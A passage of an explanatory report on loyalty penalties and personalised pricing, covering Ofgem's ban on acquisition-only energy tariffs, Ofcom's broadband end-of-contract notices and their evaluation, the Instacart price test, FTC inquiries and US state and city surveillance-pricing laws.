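The last exception would allow a tariff for owners of electric cars, for example, but not one for people who had recently changed supplier.

Existing energy customers benefit directly from the ban only if they choose a new deal. Those who stay on the default tariff have to rely on the energy price cap. The ban mainly helps people who are willing to choose a new deal but cannot or do not want to change supplier. In insurance, the firm must cap the renewal price even if the customer does nothing.

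### Cheaper deals for existing customers only

A week before the ban began, Ofgem exempted fixed deals open only to existing customers. It reasoned that these retention deals did not threaten market stability and could benefit the customers who took them. The exemption does not cover variable tariffs, and a supplier must notify Ofgem within five days of starting to use it.

British energy suppliers can therefore offer cheaper tariffs to existing customers only, but not to new customers only, the reverse of the Irish insurance rule. One argument for this is that keeping a customer costs less than winning one, because the supplier does not have to advertise or pay a comparison site.

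However, the exemption does not require suppliers to offer a retention deal to all existing customers. Suppose two customers reach the end of their fixed deals on the same day. The supplier offers £1,550 to the one who has switched often and £1,650 to the one who has never left. Both are existing customers, but the one less likely to leave pays £100 more. Ofgem acknowledged in *Future of the Ban on Acquisition-only Tariffs (BAT) beyond March 2025* (2024) that the exemption might encourage this kind of discrimination. A consumer group asked it to stop suppliers from choosing who gets a deal based on how likely each customer is to switch, and one supplier suggested new guidance or an amendment. Ofgem left the exemption unchanged, though it said it felt less strongly about this than about keeping the ban.

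Retention deals also make a penalty harder to detect from the tariff list. One supplier pointed out that licence rules already require firms to publish these deals, but comparison sites complained that suppliers limited their access to the deals. Even a complete list would show only which deals existed, so an auditor would need records of who received each offer to find out whether suppliers gave the best ones to customers who were likely to leave.

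### Ofgem's change of mind in 2024

Ofgem let the Market Stabilisation Charge expire in March 2024. In May it proposed ending the ban that October, six months early. Ofgem's *Statutory Consultation on the Future of the Ban on Acquisition-only Tariffs (“BAT”)* (2024) argued that the ban had served its purpose and that keeping it would probably cost customers more than it saved them.

Ofgem based this view largely on a model of how suppliers and customers would behave with and without the ban. It divided suppliers into three groups by size and assumed a one-off fall in prices of 25%, or 35% in a more extreme version. For each scenario, it estimated how many people would switch, what they would pay and how much suppliers would lose on energy bought in advance. In most scenarios, customers gained more from ending the ban than suppliers lost. The ban changed suppliers' earnings before interest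 and tax by no more than about one percentage point, so Ofgem concluded that ending it would not put them at serious risk.

The result depended on how suppliers would respond to having to offer everyone the same deal. Keeping the ban had the better result if suppliers gave existing customers the low prices they would otherwise have offered only to new ones, but Ofgem thought this was implausible given past behaviour. It also found that the ban had done little to bring in inactive customers. In its surveys from 2022 to 2024, people who had previously engaged with the market were still two to three and a half times as likely to switch supplier as those who had not.

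Two and a half months later, Ofgem decided to keep the ban. Its *Decision on the Future of the Ban on Acquisition-only Tariffs (BAT)* (2024) said the core of the quantitative analysis had not changed, but Ofgem now gave more weight to consumer trust than to the modelled savings for active customers. Ofgem also wanted to observe the ban for longer in a calmer market, without the Market Stabilisation Charge.

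Nine of the ten suppliers that responded had opposed ending the ban early, as had all four consumer groups. All five comparison sites and other intermediaries had supported it. The consumer champion Martin Lewis had also called for an end to the ban to stimulate competition and lower prices, in MoneySavingExpert's *Plans to end ban on acquisition-only energy tariffs "better late than never"* (2024). Commercial interests explain some of this split. Comparison sites earn money when people switch, while a supplier with many customers benefits if rivals must spend more to win them over. The consumer groups had no such interest, and Ofgem's model had not captured their concern about customers in debt.

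### Yearly renewals to 2028

In November 2024 Ofgem extended the ban to March 2026, calling the decision "finely balanced". Its *Renewal of Ban on Acquisition-only Tariffs (BAT) After March 2026* (2025) proposed extending it for another year, which Ofgem approved in November 2025. On 10 November 2026 Ofgem decided to keep both the ban and the exemption until at least 31 March 2028, according to the outcome page of its *Renewal of Ban on Acquisition-only Tariffs (BAT) after March 2027* (2026).

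Over this period Ofgem reversed the burden of proof. In May 2024 it wanted a compelling reason to keep the ban. In its August 2026 consultation on the latest renewal, it said it would need compelling evidence that the ban was actively damaging the market before removing it (Ofgem, 2026). Its default is to renew the ban each year until it decides whether to make it permanent.

Market stability is also a reason for the ban again. Two suppliers failed in 2025, and conflict in the Middle East pushed wholesale prices up again in 2026. Ofgem has restored the licence condition that lets it use the Market Stabilisation Charge, which it describes as potentially more powerful than the ban.

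### The evidence for keeping it

In its consumer survey of February and March 2026, Ofgem asked for the first time who should get suppliers' best deals. Seventy percent of respondents said existing customers should get them too, even if that meant smaller discounts overall, while 22% preferred to give the cheapest deals to people who shop around, even if existing customers paid more. The End Fuel Poverty Coalition's *Ofgem called on to keep the ban on energy acquisition tariffs* reports that 78% of people in an earlier survey by the consumer group Which? thought deals for new customers only were unfair, even if they themselves might gain in the short term.

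These answers are good evidence that people support the principle, but they don't show whether the ban saves anyone money. Ofgem also notes that it did not mention possible long-term benefits of competition, such as better service, in its question. In the 2024 consultation, 60 of the 61 members of the public who responded opposed the extension, but they were part of an organised campaign, so the surveys are a better guide to public opinion.

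Customers in debt have the clearest need for the ban. A supplier may be able to block a customer from leaving over a debt more than 28 days old or, for those with prepayment meters, a debt of more than £500 per fuel. Blocked customers can choose only from their current supplier's tariffs. In early 2026, households owed a record £4.79 billion in payments more than 91 days late, up from £4.15 billion a year earlier. In the 2026 survey, 24% of people constantly struggling with their bills had changed tariff with the same supplier in the previous six months, compared with 17% of all customers.

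People in difficulty use their own supplier's deals, but Ofgem has not shown how many were blocked from leaving or how much the ban saved them. Some consumers suggested making it easier for people in debt to switch suppliers, which would give them access to the whole market. Citizens Advice's *Response to Ofgem’s consultation on the renewal of Ban on Acquisition-only Tariffs* supported keeping the ban, partly because it improved choice for indebted and vulnerable customers.

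Ofgem also reports that, since 2022, fixed deals for existing customers have become better value relative to deals on the open market. This partly supports the scenario it had dismissed in 2024, but the comparison can be misleading. If the open-market deal rises from £1,600 to £1,650 while the existing customer's deal stays at £1,700, the gap narrows by £50 but the existing customer pays no less. Retention deals may also explain part of the improvement.

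The ban's main drawback is for people who shop around. Ofgem accepts that it probably leaves them with fewer cheap deals, because large suppliers are less willing to offer a deep discount to everyone. New suppliers may still offer low prices, since they have few existing customers. Ofgem's 2026 paper does not estimate how much people who shop around lose or how much existing customers gain, so it cannot show which is larger.

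### What Ofgem cannot isolate

Ofgem says it is difficult to isolate the ban's effect on trust. In 2026, 45% of people trusted suppliers to treat customers fairly, up from 41% in 2025 and around 35% between mid-2022 and January 2024. The ban was in force throughout, so it cannot by itself explain the rise.

The evidence on competition has the same problem. Until March 2024 the ban operated alongside the Market Stabilisation Charge, in a market still recovering from the crisis. The share of customers on fixed deals grew from about 9% in July 2023 to 40% in April 2026, then fell to 34% by June as wholesale prices rose. Energy UK's *Switching report April 2026* (2026) recorded 286,298 electricity customers changing supplier that April, 18% fewer than a year earlier. In Ofgem's survey, more than three times as many people had changed tariff with their own supplier as had moved to another, up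 from twice as many in the period to January 2024. The ban may have encouraged people to stay and choose a new deal, but changes in energy prices could also have done so.

Like the British insurance ban, the rule applied to every firm from the same day, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Ofgem has relied mainly on modelling and trends over time.

### The comparison sites' objections

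| Objection | Ofgem's response |
|---|---|
| Active customers pay more | Accepts that they probably have fewer cheap deals, but gives more weight to trust and to customers who cannot switch |
| The price cap already protects inactive customers | Agrees for default tariffs, but says customers on fixed deals need protection too |
| The ban weakens competition and discourages switching | Accepts that fewer people probably change supplier, but says suppliers may compete on service and more people may switch tariff with their own supplier |
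| Retention deals are hard to compare | Promised in 2024 to clarify existing rules, but left the exemption unchanged |

The objection about the price cap is correct for people who never choose a deal, as Ofgem also said in May 2024, but it does not address customers in debt who want a fixed deal and cannot leave their supplier. Customer satisfaction with service has improved gradually since 2023 and is at its highest since the survey began in 2018. But Ofgem said in its May 2024 paper that service got worse while the ban was in force, so neither trend is good evidence of the ban's effects.

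One comparison site suggested ways to soften the ban, such as allowing new-customer deals within a limited price gap or exempting suppliers that cut their default tariffs well below the cap. It also proposed a trial that would lift the ban in a few areas and keep it elsewhere. The trial could show how much new customers saved and whether existing customers in the same areas paid more. Ofgem said it would consider the suggestions when deciding whether to make the ban permanent.

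## Broadband and mobile: notices and voluntary caps instead of a ban

In energy, a regulator can often find a loyalty penalty in a supplier's published tariffs. Loyalty penalties are harder to find in broadband, because many customers negotiate prices that aren't published. In research for Ofcom's *Helping consumers get better deals* (2019), 53% of broadband customers within their minimum term said they had bargained successfully with their provider. Ofcom therefore needed to know what each customer paid.

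It obtained records on more than 20 million customers from the largest providers and sorted them into three groups. In November 2018, 21% were new customers on their first contract. Another 39% had renewed their contract with the same provider. The remaining 41%, or 8.8 million people, were out of contract, 3.3 million of them for at least two years.

Ofcom compared each out-of-contract customer's price with the average that the same provider charged other groups for a similar service. Unlike the FCA, it did not measure margins. That matters less in broadband than in insurance, because the cost of supplying a given package varies much less between customers than expected claims do.

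| Provider | Customers out of contract | Extra per month compared with new customers | Extra per month compared with renewed customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT | 31% | £12.70 | £7.50 |
| EE | 28% | £7.10 | £7.50 |
| Plusnet | 41% | £9.40 | £6.50 |
| Sky | 47% | £6.90 | £5.50 |
| TalkTalk | 26% | £13.70 | £12.70 |
| Virgin Media | 56% | £8.10–£12.00 | £9.30–£11.70 |

TalkTalk had the widest gap but the smallest share of customers paying it, while Sky had a narrow gap that nearly half its customers paid. Some of TalkTalk's gap reflects call packages included in its older deals.

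### Choosing the comparison price

Ofcom's later reviews used a third comparison, the average price that a provider's customers paid for the same service. Ofcom's *Helping customers get better deals* (2021) reports that the 40% of customers who were out of contract in September 2019 paid £4.70 a month more than this average.

| Out-of-contract price compared with | Extra per month | Yearly total |
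|---|---|---|
| New customers' price, 2018 | £9–£10 | £1.0bn–£1.1bn |
| Renewed customers' price, 2018 | £8–£9 | £800m–£900m |
| Average price for the service, 2019 | £4.70 | Just under £500m |

The last gap is smaller mainly because the average includes the out-of-contract customers. Suppose that out of 100 customers, 20 are new and pay £31, 40 have renewed and pay £32, and 40 are out of contract and pay £40. The average is £35, so the out-of-contract customers pay £9 more than new customers but only £5 more than the average. If the provider charged everyone the same price and kept its revenue unchanged, each out-of-contract customer would save £5, which is why the gap from the average better measures what they would gain from a single price. The gap from the new-customer price better measures how differently the provider treats them.

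Using the average has a drawback when comparing one year with another. If *s* is the share of customers out of contract,

gap to the average = (1 − *s*) × (out-of-contract price − in-contract price).

The measured gap therefore widens when fewer people are out of contract, even if no price changes. Between 2019 and 2020 the share of customers out of contract fell from 40% to 35%, and the gap rose from £4.70 to £5.10. Putting either year's figures into the formula gives a difference of about £7.80 between out-of-contract and in-contract prices. This estimate is approximate because Ofcom compared prices within each provider and service, but it suggests that the penalty for an individual customer barely changed.

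### Whether it is a penalty on loyalty

Ofcom called the term "loyalty penalty" misleading and preferred to describe the gap with new-customer prices as a cost of disengagement. Customers could close about 80% of the gap by renewing with their existing provider, and a third of renewed customers paid less than the average new customer.

The distinction helps in choosing a remedy, since many customers could solve the problem without switching providers. But an out-of-contract customer still pays more than a new one for a similar service. Few chose to pay more so they could leave at any time. Only 3% of customers gave that reason unprompted for doing nothing when their contract ended, and another 3% picked it from a list.

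Renewing did not guarantee a good price either. Providers' internal documents showed that some based renewal offers on a customer's "risk factor", or how likely the customer was to leave. If two customers had the same tenure and package, one who had previously contacted the retention team might get an offer close to the new-customer price, while one who had never contacted it might get a higher one.

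Vulnerable customers were only slightly more likely to be out of contract, at 43% compared with 41% overall. In 2019, vulnerable customers who were out of contract paid £4.40 a month above the average price, compared with £4.70 for all out-of-contract customers. The figures for vulnerable customers cover only people whom providers had recorded as vulnerable.

### Notices, reminders and promises

Since 15 February 2020, broadband, mobile, home phone and pay-TV companies have had to notify customers before their minimum term ends. Ofcom's policy page, *Helping consumers get better deals* (2018), describes the rules. Ofcom expects providers to send the notice 10 to 40 days before the term ends. The notice must give the end date, any change in price or service, and the provider's best deals, including discounts open only to new customers. People who stay out of contract get a reminder of the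 best deals at least once a year.

Ofcom also negotiated voluntary commitments with the main broadband providers.

| Provider | For customers generally | For customers recorded as vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| BT (not its EE or Plusnet brands) | A cap on the gap between in-contract and out-of-contract prices, for contracts ending from February 2020 | A one-off automatic cut for those paying above the new cap |
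| Sky | A gap of no more than £5 a month when a customer signs or renews | |
| TalkTalk | New-customer prices available to existing customers through notices and reminders | A yearly review, with an automatic move to the best tariff after three months without a reply |
| Virgin Media | | A yearly price review |

BT and Sky also agreed to offer existing customers new-customer prices through the notices. Virgin Media did not, so its notices showed existing customers discounts they generally could not get without leaving.

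By September 2020 the gap for vulnerable customers had fallen from £4.40 to £2.30, while the gap for all out-of-contract customers had risen slightly. The notices are unlikely to explain this, because vulnerable out-of-contract customers had become more active at about the same rate as everyone else. The commitments are a better explanation, because several of them lowered the price without the customer having to act.

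### Customers who had paid off their phones

Ofcom measured how much mobile customers were still paying for phones they had paid off. It compared what out-of-contract customers paid for deals that bundled a phone with calls and data against the price of a similar SIM-only deal, which has no phone. The difference totalled £182 million in 2018. From February 2020 every major provider except Three gave these customers a discount, though the size varied and some discounts removed only part of the difference.

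By 2020 the total had fallen to £83 million. Bundles also fell from 50% of monthly contracts to 39% in those two years, while the share of bundle customers who were out of contract stayed at 11%. If the number of monthly contracts was roughly stable, the decline of bundles alone would have reduced the total to about £142 million. Most of the fall therefore came from a smaller excess per customer, which is what the discounts should have produced.

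### Ofcom's test of the notices

At first, Ofcom compared behaviour before and after the notices began. The share of broadband customers who renewed or switched within three months of their contract end date rose from 47% in July 2019 to 62% in September 2020. But activity also rose among people who were already out of contract, from 10% to 17%. Few of them had received a reminder by then, so something besides the notices was making customers more active.

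Ofcom's *End-of-contract notifications* (2022) uses a regression discontinuity design to isolate the effect of the notices, comparing customers whose contracts ended just before a cut-off date with those whose contracts ended just after it. Customers had signed at least six months earlier, so which side of the date they fell on was largely chance. For most providers, the cut-off was 26 March 2020, 40 days after the rules took effect, by which time everyone reaching the end of a contract should have had a notice.

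Ofcom used about 3.1 million contracts from six providers, ending up to 90 days before or after the cut-off, and estimated

renewed = α + β × notice + time trend + unexplained remainder.

Here "renewed" is 1 if the customer signed a new contract with the same provider between 40 days before and 30 days after the old one ended, and 0 otherwise. "Notice" is 1 for contracts ending after the cut-off. The time trend can follow a different curve before and after the cut-off, and β is the jump between the two curves at the cut-off. Ofcom often lacked the date when people switched provider, so it left them out.

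| Provider | Rise in renewals, 90-day window | Rise in renewals, 60-day window | Monthly price effect, 90-day window | Monthly price effect, 60-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plusnet | 13 points | 16 points | Not significant | +£7.92 |
| BT | 10 points | 17 points | +£2.45 | −£1.55 |
| Virgin Media | 10 points | 8 points | −£7.74 | Not significant |
| Sky | 8 points | 10 points | −£9.26 | −£3.25 |
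| TalkTalk | 3 points | 2 points | +£7.81 | +£12.94 |
| EE | 10 points | 8 points | Not significant | −£5.46 |

EE's result does not measure the effect of the notices. EE had written to customers in January and February about a price rise and included contract offers, so Ofcom moved the cut-off to 3 February, where a graph showed renewals jumping. Choosing the date because of that jump makes the calculation likely to find an effect.

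For BT, Sky, Plusnet and TalkTalk, the cut-off fell at the start of the first Covid lockdown. Call centres lost staff, some providers suspended their notices, and people working from home needed better connections. This method cannot separate those changes from the effect of the notices. Virgin Media provides cleaner evidence because it started sending notices earlier, for contracts ending from 15 February. Its renewals rose by 8 to 10 percentage points, so the notices probably prompted a useful number of people to act.

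The estimates of the price effects are much less reliable. Ofcom wanted to know how the price changed for people who renewed because of a notice, but no record identifies them. So it used a "fuzzy" version of the same design, which in effect divides the jump in the average price by the jump in renewals. At TalkTalk, where renewals rose by less than 3 points, a change of about 20p in the average price becomes an estimated £7.81 for each person who responded. BT's estimate changes from an increase to a decrease when the window shrinks to 60 days.

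Ofcom also took most of its prices from bills issued months after the notices began. Customers who paid more may have chosen faster broadband, but Ofcom could not check this with the data it had. It drew no firm conclusion about prices, and the rise in renewals does not prove that customers saved money.

Notices had less effect in mobile. In its 2024 evaluation, Ofcom found that renewals rose at Plusnet and Three when the end-of-contract notices began, fell at EE and O2, and did not change significantly elsewhere. To test the yearly reminders, Ofcom compared customers whose contracts had ended on the same date but who got their first reminder in different months. The reminders raised renewals in the month they arrived by about 5 percentage points at Three and 1 to 2 percentage points at O2 and Tesco.

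### Why Ofcom did not ban the price difference

Ofcom had less legal power over prices than the FCA. In 2019 EU telecoms rules generally prevented it from regulating a provider's retail prices unless that provider had significant market power. Ofcom said the few exceptions would not let it cap the difference between in-contract and out-of-contract prices across the market. Through the voluntary commitments, BT and Sky accepted limits that Ofcom could not simply have ordered.

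It also argued against removing the difference altogether. It expected that providers would then raise new customers' prices to make up the lost revenue (a waterbed effect), and providers building full-fibre networks need discounts to attract customers. People on low incomes were more likely than average to be on a first contract with a new provider (27% compared with 21%), so some of them would have lost a discount. In 2021 Ofcom decided that no further intervention was needed at that time.

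Critics object that this leaves customers to do the work. In a 2019 letter to the CMA, the business secretary, Greg Clark, wrote "nor should consumers have to work so hard to get a fair deal". Citizens Advice's *Smoke, mirrors and megabits* argues that the process of taking out a broadband contract does not work well for everyone, and raises concerns that vulnerable customers are not treated fairly. It also describes Ofcom's limits on price rises during a contract as inadequate and calls for a complete ban on such rises.

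There is good evidence for part of this criticism. According to ISPreview UK's *Ofcom Find 532,000 UK Consumers Taking Social Broadband and Mobile Tariffs* (2026), a summary of Ofcom's latest pricing report, 19% of people over 64 had switched a communications service in the past year, compared with 29% of those aged 25 to 44. Providers can also obstruct people who respond to a notice. In July 2026 Ofcom fined Virgin Media £28 million for making it difficult to cancel, as Jackson reported in *Ofcom Hit Virgin Media UK with £28m Fine for Preventing Contract Cancellations* (2026). However, most customers told Ofcom they were happy with their deal and would stay even if they could save money elsewhere.

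### Whether the penalty has shrunk

Fewer people now pay the loyalty penalty. Ofcom (2026) puts the share of broadband customers out of contract at 28%, down from 40% in 2019. The notices probably contributed, but so did new full-fibre networks and a simpler switching process that began in September 2024.

It is less clear how far the gap for each customer has narrowed. Ofcom reports that in-contract customers spend £7 to £9 a month less than out-of-contract ones, and that this difference "narrowed significantly" in the past year. In September 2026 it told customers that being out of contract on a bundle costs £108 more a year, or £9 a month, according to Martin-Smith's *Ofcom Says One in Three Are Overpaying* (2026), an article on a broadband comparison site. These figures are not comparable with the earlier £4.70, which measured the gap to an average that included out-of-contract customers.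 They are closer to the £7.80 implied by the 2019 and 2020 data, although differences in spending can also reflect bigger packages.

The gap between advertised list and promotional prices suggests a clearer fall. In early 2019 the list price of a broadband and landline deal was about £8 a month above the promotional price for standard speeds and £10 above it for superfast. In the 2026 report the gap ranged from £4 for standard broadband to £8 for ultrafast, the quickest tier. But advertised prices don't include the discounts customers negotiate.

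The total penalty in broadband appears to have fallen, mostly because fewer people are out of contract. The share of customers out of contract fell from 40% to 28%, which would have cut the total by 30% if the gap per customer and the number of broadband customers had stayed the same since 2019.

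## Prices set from personal data in the United States: outside tests and new laws

British and Irish regulators found loyalty penalties in records that firms had to hand over. In the United States, consumer groups suspected that shops were using personal data to charge some people more but could not demand records, so they tested prices from the outside. American lawmakers usually call the practice surveillance pricing. Their laws focus on the use of personal data in general, including a customer's purchase history.

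### How a matched test works

In a matched test for a loyalty penalty, 20 people with new accounts and 20 with old ones could look up the same jar of peanut butter, and an auditor would compare their prices. To rule out ordinary reasons for a price difference, everyone must look at the same moment and choose the same branch, because prices change during the day and differ between branches. The auditor must also check that everyone saw the same item, because the website may show a different size if a jar is out of stock.

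Once these things match, the jar costs the shop the same whoever buys it, so a price gap is also a gap in margin.

Comparing one old account with one new account is not enough, because the seller may be trying out prices at random. Suppose half of all shoppers see $4.70 and the other half see $5.10, whatever their history. The averages for the two groups of testers will still differ a little by luck. A gap that luck would exceed only about one time in twenty is roughly

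2 × s × √(2 / n),

where s is the standard deviation of the prices (a measure of how widely they spread) and n is the number of testers in each group. Here s is 20 cents and n is 20, so the old accounts would have to pay about 13 cents more on average before the auditor had good evidence of a loyalty penalty.

Computer scientists began running tests like this on shopping and travel websites in the early 2010s, loading the same page from different places, devices and accounts. Journalists have used simpler versions. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) describes a San Francisco reporter who changed a web browser's location and found that people in Phoenix and the Midwest paid less than San Franciscans for the same New York hotel rooms.

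### The Instacart test

Instacart is an American service for ordering groceries from supermarkets. In 2022 it bought Eversight, whose software runs pricing experiments. In September 2025 the think tank Groundwork Collaborative tested Instacart's prices with two non-profits, the product-testing group Consumer Reports and the journalism group More Perfect Union. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests, covering three Safeway and two Target stores.

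In four of the tests, volunteers joined an hour-long video call, and researchers helped them put the same 18 to 20 items in their Instacart baskets. The volunteers took screenshots of the prices, answered a survey and left without buying anything. The fifth test took place in a conference room about a mile from the store.

| Other possible cause of a price gap | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
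| Prices changed during the day | Had everyone shop at the same time |
| Branches charged different prices | Gave everyone the same store address |
| Delivery affected the price | Chose collection from the store or, for Target, used the store's address for delivery |
| Items were out of stock or came in another size | Dropped unavailable items and rejected screenshots of the wrong product |
| Shoppers were in different places | Ran one test with everyone in the same room, which gave similar results |

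The researchers received prices from 437 people but could use only 193 submissions. Many of the others lacked some screenshots or showed the wrong size, quantity or store. The volunteers were also unrepresentative, since many were active Consumer Reports members and all could shop, take screenshots and follow a video call at once. Neither problem casts much doubt on the main finding that people saw different prices for the same groceries at the same time.

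Of the items tested, 74% had more than one price. Where prices varied, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. At one Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs had five prices between $3.99 and $4.79. The gaps were smaller for whole baskets because few shoppers got the highest price on everything.

| Store | Lowest basket total listed | Highest basket total listed | Difference |
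|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8% |
| Safeway, Washington (first store) | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4% |
| Safeway, Washington (second store) | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4% |
| Target, North Canton | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7% |
| Target, Saint Paul | $81.24 | $86.78 | 7% |

Groundwork Collaborative put the average difference at about 7%, slightly more than these totals imply. Instacart estimates that a household of four spends $17,424 a year on groceries. Groundwork applied the 7% to that figure and warned that the price differences could cost a family about $1,200 a year. That is the gap between a family that always gets the highest total and one that always gets the lowest. If Instacart assigned prices at random each time, the average family would lose much less. In North Canton, the average shopper paid about 2% more than the lowest total, which would be roughly $350 a year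 on the same spending.

The researchers also found that shoppers saw different "original" prices, which a comparison of final prices would have missed. Everyone at one Safeway saw the same $3.99 price for a box of crackers, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.93, $5.99 or $6.69. Some shoppers therefore thought they were getting a bigger discount than others who paid the same.

### Random trials or personal data?

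The test did not show that Instacart used personal data to set prices. The researchers compared prices by age, race, gender, income and use of Instacart, first one trait at a time and then several together in a regression. The differences were small and not statistically significant.

The price differences also fit a random trial. At each store, nearly all shoppers fell into a few groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for each item. Instacart told the researchers that it assigned customers to these groups at random, by product category and location, without using personal or demographic data.

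But the test could not rule out a small loyalty penalty. The researchers did not collect shopping histories in the Safeway tests, so only the two Target tests could show whether regular users paid more. The survey in those tests asked how often people had used Instacart, not how long they had been customers. The samples were also small, and the basket totals in North Canton had a standard deviation of about $2.10. With 20 regular users and 20 others, the formula above gives $1.33, so a penalty of less than about 1.5% of the bill could easily have gone unnoticed.

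*Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026), a slide presentation by two members of the testing organisations, compares Instacart's denial with patents that mention purchase history, income and whether a customer is new to a brand. Instacart replied that patents use "overly broad language to preserve optionality". The patents are evidence of what the company considered doing, but not of what it did in September 2025. Instacart acknowledged that brands advertising on its platform may use data on customers' behaviour to choose discounts. Its website also said retailers and brands could target offers at new or existing customers, which is one way to create a loyalty penalty.

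Instacart also said that most customers saw the standard price. Gardner and Gedye objected that 92% of shoppers paid more than the lowest price, but that figure comes from the Seattle store alone and does not contradict the company. At that store, 62% of shoppers saw the highest price for a box of crackers, $4.89. If $4.89 was the standard price, most shoppers there saw it and the rest got a discount. The test could not determine which price was standard, so it could not distinguish discounts from surcharges.

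Instacart said ten retail partners were running the trials to learn what mattered to shoppers. Target was not one of them and said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge for its own costs, and had been testing how large that charge should be. Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reported that on 22 December 2025 Instacart stopped showing customers different prices for the same item at the same store.

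The volunteers found price differences that shoppers could not have seen on their own, and the publicity helped end them. But the volunteers had to rely on Instacart's own account of how it chose the prices.

### What the FTC learned from pricing firms

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, can use Section 6(b) of the FTC Act to order companies to provide information for a study, even if it has no particular enforcement case in mind. In July 2024 it sent such orders to eight companies that it thought offered surveillance pricing products and services.

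FTC staff published initial findings in a set of research summaries in January 2025 (FTC, 2025). The findings drew on documents from six of the firms, including Mastercard, McKinsey and the pricing software company PROS. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the tools could use a shopper's location, demographics, shopping habits and mouse movements on a web page.

The findings showed that sellers could buy tools for personalised pricing, but not how many sellers used them or what any customer paid. The staff summaries discussed only hypothetical uses, as the law firm BCLP noted in *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025). Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, voted against publication. In his dissent, he cited the staff's own statement that much more work was needed to identify definite effects on prices.

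The main weakness of the FTC's first study was its choice of companies. The FTC sent orders to firms that supplied tools and advice, but the sellers held the records of what each customer paid. The FCA and the Central Bank of Ireland had gone straight to the companies that set insurance prices. The FTC could do something similar, but its first study did not produce a comparable measurement. In August 2026 the agency still described the extent of personalised pricing as "not well understood".

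The FTC turned to sellers on 28 October 2026, when it ordered nine companies to explain how they set prices (FTC (2026)). The companies are Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target (James (2026), *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). Each has 45 days to reply after receiving its order, so the first answers are due around mid-December. According to Smalley (2026), in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*, the FTC wants to know whether prices vary with personal data or loyalty programme membership, and has asked for the "inputs, tools and procedures" used to set them. Knowing the inputs would help answer the question that the Instacart volunteers could not settle. To measure a loyalty penalty, the FTC would also need prices and costs for individual customers.

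### The FTC's proposed disclosure rule

Two months earlier, the FTC had set out how it might use existing law against personalised pricing. *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) accepts that Congress has not given the agency power to ban the practice in all circumstances. But the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and it argues that hiding the fact that a price is personalised will often be one.

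If shoppers reasonably expect everyone to see the same price, a seller should tell them that the price is personalised, on what basis, and what types of data it used. Calling a price "specially selected" would not be enough. One of the FTC's examples is a ride-hailing company that charges a customer more after learning from data that they have no rival apps on their phone. This resembles price walking because the company charges more to someone it thinks is unlikely to shop around.

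The draft also covers misleading discounts. A seller may have deceived customers if they think their purchase history earned them a lower price, when the seller actually used data about their income to raise it. However, a seller that openly bases prices on willingness to pay, estimated from past purchases through the same account, would probably meet the disclosure standard. The FTC takes no position on whether such a price could still be unfair. A clearly disclosed loyalty penalty might therefore be acceptable.

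The FTC voted 2–0 on 19 August 2026 to seek public comment on the draft, and later extended the deadline to 25 September, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026). It does not appear to have adopted a final version. Even a final statement would not be binding, and the FTC would have to prove in each case that the seller had broken an existing law.

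### What the state and city laws forbid

States and cities have gone further than the FTC. *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, compares the main state laws. *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026), by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, covers three of them in more detail.

| Law | Where it applies | What it forbids | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York State disclosure rule | Sellers generally, with exemptions | Showing a personalised price without a notice | In force since November 2025 |
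| Maryland | Untaxed food from large food shops and delivery services | Using personal data to charge one customer more | In force since October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retailers and food delivery services | Using personal data to customise prices, apart from listed discounts and other exceptions | From July 2027 |
| New Jersey | Groceries and household supplies | Using personal data to vary prices, apart from uniform discounts and other exceptions | From August 2027 |
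| Seattle | The city | Surveillance pricing | Signed in October 2026 |
| New York City | Retailers and other businesses | Using personal data to charge people different prices, apart from genuine discounts | Council approved it on 12 November 2026 |

New York State requires sellers to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Groundwork Collaborative pointed out that this notice doesn't tell shoppers which data the seller used or whether the price went up or down. Connecticut's notice is more useful because it discloses that the seller increased the price. The requirement applies to online sales by businesses outside the retail ban, unless the price is a discount or a genuine market price.

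The other big difference is in enforcement. Maryland's attorney general must give a business 45 days to fix a violation before taking action, and customers cannot sue under the act. New Jersey lets customers sue for three times their losses, though they may struggle to prove what they would have paid without personalised pricing. New York City's consumer department will be able to fine a business up to $1,000 per violation.

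New York State may soon have a broader ban. Its legislature passed the One Fair Price Act on 4 June 2026, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by 13 November, according to Smalley. The act would replace the disclosure rule with a ban on using personal data to offer customers different prices, and raise the maximum penalty to $20,000 for repeat violations. Godoy (2026) reported in *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data* that businesses could still offer discounts to groups such as teachers and through loyalty programmes. The act also exempts certain insurance activities, so it may not cover the kind of price walking that the FCA found. Hochul could sign it on condition that the legislature amends it in 2027, and those amendments might weaken it.

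### A loyalty penalty presented as a discount

Maryland and Connecticut exempt some offers intended to keep customers. A seller could use these exemptions to charge loyal customers more without adding a surcharge.

Suppose a grocery delivery service uses purchase histories to predict which customers are likely to leave. It wants to charge those customers $110 for a basket and charge customers who are likely to stay $120, even though the basket costs the same to supply.

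| How the service presents the prices | Customer likely to leave | Customer likely to stay |
|---|---|---|
| Standard price of $110, with a personal surcharge | $110 | $110 + $10 = $120 |
| Standard price of $120, with a retention discount | $120 − $10 = $110 | $120 |

The customer who is likely to stay pays $10 extra in both rows. In Maryland, the surcharge would be illegal because the service used personal data to set a higher price for a particular customer. The discount would probably be legal because the act allows promotional offers and temporary discounts aimed at retaining existing customers, and the service would charge nobody more than its standard price.

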